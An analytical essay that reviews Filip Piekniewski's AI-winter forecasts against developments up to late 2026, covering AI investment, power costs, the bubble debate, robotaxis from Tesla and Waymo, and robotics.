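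Higher spending makes the complaint about waste more serious, but waste can occur without an AI winter, since investors can fund a bad idea for years. Meanwhile, Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid for it. Most of these tools are free or nearly free, so much of the benefit goes to users and doesn't repay investors.

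### Can an undated forecast fail?

The Hacker News commenter who complained of cherry-picking in 2025 also accused Piekniewski, in a thread copied by frontpage, of "adjusting the timeline when the previous prediction fails to materialize". The deeper problem is that his 2018 forecast had no timeline, so it can always come true later and he never has to admit a mistake. His argument that hype lags behind reality makes the forecast even harder to disprove, because an empty conference would support it but a sold-out one would not count against it.

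Piekniewski held other people to dates. He could fault Kurzweil's chart for running late only because Kurzweil had put years on it.

The best reply is that people can recognize a bubble without being able to predict when it will burst. Piekniewski had compared an AI winter to a stock market crash for this reason. In the addendum, he responded to readers who objected that AI, unlike in earlier booms, was already making money. He argued that current earnings don't matter by themselves, because a winter follows when returns fall short of what investors expected for the amount they put in.

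This is a sound account of how booms end, but to be useful it needs estimates of how much investors expected and how much the technology could plausibly earn, and Piekniewski gave neither. He argued that the biggest bets were on self-driving cars, the application he thought least likely to materialize. He didn't allow for another use of deep learning becoming valuable enough to justify the spending.

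Even if AI was in a bubble, the technology could still be good. Around the start of 2020, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning to Love the AI Bubble* found that enthusiasm for AI had "most of the trappings of a financial bubble" but expected it to create more value than havoc. On the forum Tildes, a practitioner who had lived through the end of the last AI winter recalled that the media hype disappeared, but researchers and companies never stopped using the techniques developed before that winter.

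His 2019 statements are easier to judge, because if a bubble "is bursting", investment should soon fall. It did not fall for more than two years, and by then the annual total had more than tripled.

### The electricity bill

In November 2019 Piekniewski gave a physical reason why the boom would end. Chipmakers were still fitting more transistors onto each chip, but Koomey's law, the observation that the computing a machine can do per unit of electricity doubles at regular intervals, was slowing. If efficiency stopped improving, he reasoned, a system that took millions of dollars' worth of electricity to train would cost about as much in future, and larger ones would cost more. He wrote that AI's "hyper-growth party" would "soon be busted by the utility company".

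This argument omits that engineers can also save electricity by improving the software. Grunewald cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result on ImageNet every 4 to 25 months. Electricity is also a fairly small part of the cost of computing. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, beginning in 2027. Running at full power all year, that capacity would use about 39 billion kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 8 cents each, the bill would be about $3.2 billion a year, or roughly 5% of the contract's average annual cost. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore be unlikely to end the project.

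Piekniewski was right that power would become a serious concern. Companies now describe computing deals in gigawatts, and in December 2025 Alphabet announced that it would buy the energy and data centre developer Intersect for $4.75 billion plus its debt. The main difficulty is getting enough power to a site quickly, since power plants and grid connections take years to build. This limits where and how fast companies can expand. Power constraints had not stopped the growth by late 2026, though seven years earlier he had expected them to do so "soon".

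### The bubble debate in 2026

The financial case for a bubble is much stronger now than it was in 2018. In the warning that Reuters reported in November 2026, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures. Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Piekniewski had noticed a small case in 2019, when he passed on rumours that a large part of the $1 billion Microsoft had promised OpenAI would return to Microsoft as cloud fees.

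Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, also thinks the stock market "looks bubbly". He bases this on the ratio of share prices to company earnings, the kind of measure the 2018 forecast lacked. Investment is also concentrated. The United States received 83% of private AI investment in 2025, and 28 funding deals exceeded $1 billion each. *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India's AI Summit*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the danger as an OpenAI bubble rather than a general one. It discusses whether US capital markets can keep financing such heavy investment until the revenue arrives.

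A crash could do lasting damage. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the language model boom with the expert systems boom of the 1980s and notes that busts reduce research funding as well as commercial investment.

Even so, a crash would not by itself prove Piekniewski right. Investment would have to fall by 86% from its 2025 level to return to its 2018 level. Share prices in British railways fell by about 60% between 1845 and 1850, as Grunewald points out, but the railways still changed the country permanently. Investors had paid too much for a technology that worked. Piekniewski predicted that deep learning itself would disappoint, starting with self-driving cars, and that investment would then dry up. A crash would support him if investors left because AI systems had proved unable to do useful work, but much less if they left because companies had borrowed too much to build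 them.

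## The claims about self-driving cars and robots

Piekniewski made his most specific forecasts about self-driving cars, which he had criticised since 2016. He thought they would fail because AI didn't understand the physical world well enough to handle situations nobody had prepared it for.

### Corner cases and fat tails

Engineers use the term "corner case" for a rare situation, such as a sofa in the fast lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. In *Farcical Self-Delusion* (December 2021), Piekniewski described current AI as statistical and effectively "short tailed". It relies on the assumption that each category of things in the world forms a compact cluster that a fairly static model can approximate, and he thought this assumption "wrong at the foundation".

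He explained the idea more fully in a Twitter thread of August 2022, which New Savanna's *Some statistical problems with AI* (2022) reproduces. In a short-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, extreme values are so rare that a moderate sample gives a reliable average. In a fat-tailed one, extremes turn up often enough to keep upsetting the average. His example was the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a value larger than *x* is

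*P*(*X* > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)^α

Here *m* is the smallest possible value and α sets how quickly the tail thins out. When α is 1, doubling *x* only halves the probability. On a bell curve, going from three standard deviations above the mean to six cuts the probability more than a millionfold. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the sample average never converges, however large the sample.

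Piekniewski then asked readers to assume that the images a car might see in corner cases are fat-tailed too. If so, each new corner case will almost certainly look unlike all the earlier ones, and collecting more examples won't help. He thought Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) program was built on collecting such examples. He argued that people cope with strange events because they work out the mechanisms that produce them.

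The argument depends on that assumption, and the only support for it in the thread is the industry's years of struggle. The argument also sets too high a standard, because a car doesn't need a model of the average corner case to respond acceptably. Slowing down or stopping is acceptable in many situations that look nothing alike.

More driving can also help when there is no end to the kinds of surprise a car may meet. Suppose the most common kind is four times as frequent as the second most common, nine times as frequent as the third, and so on. After a hundred times as much driving, the next surprise is still about a tenth as likely to be of a new kind. This assumes that a car that has coped with one overturned lorry can cope with another, and Piekniewski doubted that neural networks generalise reliably even that far.

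### The Uber crash and the disengagement reports

In the winter post, Piekniewski called the fatal Uber crash in Arizona the biggest blow to the AI bubble. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report showed that the car's software had spent several seconds trying to identify what was in front of it. In the version VentureBeat reprinted, he argued that a person would have reacted to an obstacle first and identified it later.

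In November 2019 Piekniewski added that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and that, according to the NTSB, their design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This is damning for Uber, but it weakens the crash as evidence for his theory, because anyone who has driven in a city could have anticipated a jaywalker.

His other evidence came from California, which required companies to report disengagements, the occasions when the self-driving system fails or safety requires the test driver to take over. Piekniewski (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2018 update*, found that disengagements were about a hundred times as frequent as human crashes. Even if only one disengagement in ten would have led to a crash, the cars would still have crashed about ten times as often as people. He thought the remaining disengagements roughly reflected the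 rate of unusual events, a problem that better sensors could not solve.

He also thought progress was levelling off, though he admitted that the trend rested on "one or two data points". But in the next report, Alphabet's Waymo improved from 5,600 miles per disengagement to 11,000, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). Robohub also called disengagements a "messy" statistic, because different teams report different things.

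Piekniewski gave similar warnings himself. In *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2019 update* (Piekniewski, 2019), he wrote that he compared disengagements with crashes only because no better comparison existed, and that the cars might be somewhat safer or much less safe than the comparison suggested. In *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2020 update* (Piekniewski, 2020), he called the numbers "essentially flawed" and easy to game. They were adequate for showing that the cars of 2018 weren't ready, but were little help in estimating how long the remaining work would take.

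### His reply about Waymo

The winter post was mainly about Tesla, Uber and cars using Nvidia's system, and critics complained that it ignored Waymo. In October 2018 Piekniewski called the criticism "a bit unjustified", since he had covered Waymo extensively in other posts. He agreed that Waymo was probably the most advanced company but said it was nowhere near a serious deployment, let alone a profitable one. He cited a news investigation in which a person familiar with Waymo said that "the edge cases are endless". The reporters found that the company's cars in the Phoenix area struggled with left turns and merging onto freeways.

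The reply was a reasonable description of Waymo in 2018. But leaving Waymo, the leader, out of the winter post mattered, because a forecast that nobody will succeed is wrong if the strongest competitor succeeds.

### Tesla

In November 2019 Piekniewski predicted "exactly zero" fully autonomous Teslas in 2020, and most likely none in 2021, 2022 or 2023. He was right about all four years. Elon Musk had promised a million robotaxis for 2020, but Tesla did not start a small pilot in Austin until June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务* (刘, 2026) reports that Tesla opened rides without a monitor to the public there in January 2026.

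Tesla's progress was slow at first. Musk had planned to have 500 cars by the end of 2025, but in June 2026 only about 20 were running unsupervised, all in Austin. In California, Tesla was still using drivers, backed up by remote operators. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes a filing of 13 February 2026 in which Tesla told the state that its service there used a Level 2 system, meaning driver assistance that a person must supervise at all times. In May 2021, Piekniewski had emphasized an earlier admission to California that FSD was only Level 2.

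Tesla's robotaxi service in Texas expanded quickly in the second half of 2026. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* lists eight cities in Texas and Florida with Tesla robotaxis, in addition to the supervised cars around San Francisco. The Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, began carrying the public in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. In *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), IT之家 counts 1,507 driverless Teslas registered in Texas in mid-November, compared with 1,321 Waymos, but cautions that registered cars may not yet be carrying passengers.

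It is harder to say how many run unsupervised. In Dallas alone, robotaxis had driven 608,130 miles without a safety monitor by 18 October, and Model Y robotaxis there have run around the clock without a monitor in the driver's seat since 11 November. In December, Tesla announced that it had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that included supervised driving.

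Tesla's safety record is also hard to judge. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in Austin by mid-January, about one every 57,000 miles. In July the company told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). A critical newsletter, Motorhead (2026), found that crashes had since risen faster than mileage, and that federal reports showed remote operators intervening five times.

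Piekniewski's forecasts with specific dates about Tesla were correct, but in May 2021 he went further and wrote that it was established "beyond any uncertainty" that Tesla's self-driving was a pipe dream. The cars in Texas, whatever their safety record, show that this statement was much too strong.

### "Nothing really usable by 2025"

In his next prediction, in November 2019, Piekniewski wrote that he "would not expect anything really usable by 2025", even if somebody made a scientific breakthrough. Without one, he thought self-driving cars would probably remain a pipe dream for decades, except perhaps for slow services in small mapped areas such as a university campus. The 2025 prediction comes directly after his remarks on Tesla and might refer only to that company, in which case he was right. The prediction about decades clearly concerns self-driving cars in general.

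For several years the industry's troubles seemed to be proving Piekniewski right. *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) described a once red-hot sector that appeared to have lost its way. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in October 2022. A year later, California withdrew permission for General Motors' Cruise to operate without safety drivers after one of Cruise's cars dragged a woman along a street. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

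Just before Cruise lost its permission, Piekniewski posted a tally of the industry that listed six companies as out of business and three as struggling. Marcus called him the one person even more sceptical about driverless cars than himself. Marcus agreed that the whole industry might enter a winter if Alphabet abandoned Waymo, but he expected driverless cars to arrive eventually. He had also heard a rumour that Waymo needed a lot of custom work for each stretch of road, which would make it expensive to expand to each new city.

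Alphabet kept funding Waymo, which expanded. By February 2026 it provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas (Fortune, 2026). By September it operated in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026) or, by another count, 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). In October, Waymo announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could hail a ride (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). That month its cars passed 300 million autonomous miles (Fraga, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, 2026).

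Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used figures published by California to calculate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. That implies roughly 240,000 rides a week in September 2025, with no driver in the car. The service was "really usable" in 2025 by any ordinary meaning, so the forecast was wrong as a claim about the whole industry.

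Waymo's cars still operate only inside approved areas, but these areas cover large parts of major cities, and the cars use freeways in some of them. Freeway driving has been less dependable, and Waymo suspended it for more than two months in 2026 before gradually restoring access from the end of July. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) said in August that the company would soon begin driverless freeway tests in Dallas, the last step before offering those routes to passengers.

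Piekniewski could answer that his timetable allowed for a breakthrough, but he never said what would count as one. Waymo's account doesn't describe a sudden discovery. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, said safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI, because even the best models "still hallucinate" and a car can't reload after a mistake. Piekniewski had made much the same point about errors. Waymo dealt with this problem through more than 15 years of engineering, and its cars use detailed maps and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In 2021 Piekniewski said lidar would make Teslas much safer, though he thought it would not give a car any understanding of the scene.

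Self-driving cars still encounter corner cases. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles. The staff advise the cars in confusing places such as construction zones but don't steer them, as DSHR's Blog explains. Piekniewski was right that unusual situations would keep arising, but he underestimated how useful a car could be if it recognised most of them, stopped safely and asked a person for advice.

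### Scaling up, and the people who drive for Uber

In May 2021 Piekniewski wrote that Waymo was "in no position" to expand beyond a few geofenced suburbs. He thought its technology was too fragile, because it needed precise maps, good weather, clean sensors and a lot of maintenance. That was a defensible description of Waymo at the time, but the forecast was wrong, since Waymo now serves the centres of several large cities.

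He also predicted that Uber and Lyft drivers were "here to stay for the foreseeable future". More than five years later, people still drive most ride-hailing passengers in the United States. "Foreseeable" is too vague to score strictly, but the prediction has done well so far.

In 2018, Piekniewski doubted that Waymo could make money, and it hasn't yet shown that it can. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other businesses, so the loss isn't all Waymo's. In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger that quarter, up from 41.1% the quarter before.

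The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar mistake about timing. In January 2018 he made a set of dated forecasts, which he reviews every year. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo appears to have provided one years earlier. Brooks specified both the service and the date, so readers can estimate roughly how wrong he was.

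### Are the cars safer than people?

In his February 2018 post, Piekniewski wrote that self-driving cars would probably become safer than people one day, and that he would "gladly acknowledge it" when they did. He required a disengagement rate well below the human crash rate. But a company that runs cars without drivers can now count actual crashes, which are a better measure.

Waymo's *From the road* (2026), published in June, covered more than 220 million driverless miles in five areas. Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same places and period, and 82% fewer causing any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault.

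Piekniewski had objected in advance to such comparisons because human averages include old cars and drunk drivers. He estimated that excluding drunk drivers would at least halve the death rate. If it also halved the rate of serious crashes, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 94% to 88%, which is still very large. David Zipper of MIT's Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune, says nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The figures also come from Waymo's own analysis, but they are much stronger evidence than the disengagement reports were, and they suggest that Waymo has met the spirit of Piekniewski's 2018 condition. They don't cover Tesla, which uses cameras without lidar and has a much shorter record.

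### Robots

Robots were closer to Piekniewski's own work. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks had co-founded, closed in October 2018. This saddened Piekniewski, who thought the company had achieved a lot technically. He concluded that getting robots to do anything new outside controlled production lines was hard both as engineering and as a business.

A year later, OpenAI presented a robotic hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube after the equivalent of about 12,000 years of simulated practice. Piekniewski pointed out that a conventional program worked out the solution, that the cube sent its state by Bluetooth and that the hand succeeded only 20% of the time. He also criticized Boston Dynamics, describing its videos as a new genre of art in which an impractical robot does gymnastics.

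Robots have since improved a great deal. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented RT-2, which adapted a model trained on text and images from the web to control a robot. It succeeded 62% of the time in situations that its robot training had not covered, compared with 32% for its predecessor. The result is notable because Piekniewski thought such models had learned from the wrong material, although the tasks were simple, such as picking up objects and moving them around a table. BMW and Mercedes-Benz have also tried humanoid robots in their factories.

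A robot that does well in a trial may still fail too often for a production line that runs all day. Brooks warns in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people make badly wrong predictions when they confuse the stages between a research idea and a deployed product. Self-driving cars show how long the later stages can take. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads in 1986, decades before anyone could hail a driverless taxi. Piekniewski's claim that robots would disappoint has therefore held up better for products than for research, which is now moving quickly.

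### Cashiers and insects

In May 2021 Piekniewski predicted that AI had a high chance of eliminating the job of cashier, while drivers would be safe for some time. This followed from his rule about which errors a business can undo, but he also had a stake in the prediction through his job at Accel Robotics. Neither job has disappeared. Amazon removed its cashierless system from most of its Fresh supermarkets in the US in 2024, while driverless taxis were spreading. Low-cost errors evidently weren't enough to make cashierless technology worth buying.

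In "Singularity missed", from November 2024, Piekniewski proposed a test for machine autonomy based on insects. A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar terrain, find a particular kind of flower and return to the hive without satellite navigation. A machine with the same abilities could carry a grenade into enemy territory, choose a target, drop the grenade and return. But he wrote that the drones in Ukraine were remotely controlled.

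Some machines could already do parts of this. For decades, Israel's Harpy drone had been able to search an area for radar signals and dive onto the source without a pilot. In 2023 researchers in Zurich reported that their drone Swift had won races against three human champions, using only its onboard camera and motion sensors. They had trained it largely in simulation by deep reinforcement learning, a method Piekniewski had dismissed in 2019 as working only in simulation. Neither machine matches a bee, because the Harpy destroys itself in the attack and Swift flew a course it had practised.

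His date for human-like intelligence is weaker. Kurzweil's chart had predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach insect-level computing in 2001. Piekniewski added the delay since then to the rest of the schedule and concluded that nobody should expect human-like intelligence before the late 2040s. This works as a criticism of Kurzweil, but the new date relies on the chart's assumption that machines will match insects first, then larger animals and finally people. Language models learned to write programs and prove theorems without first learning to fly like a bee. Moravec's paradox should have led Piekniewski to expect that order.
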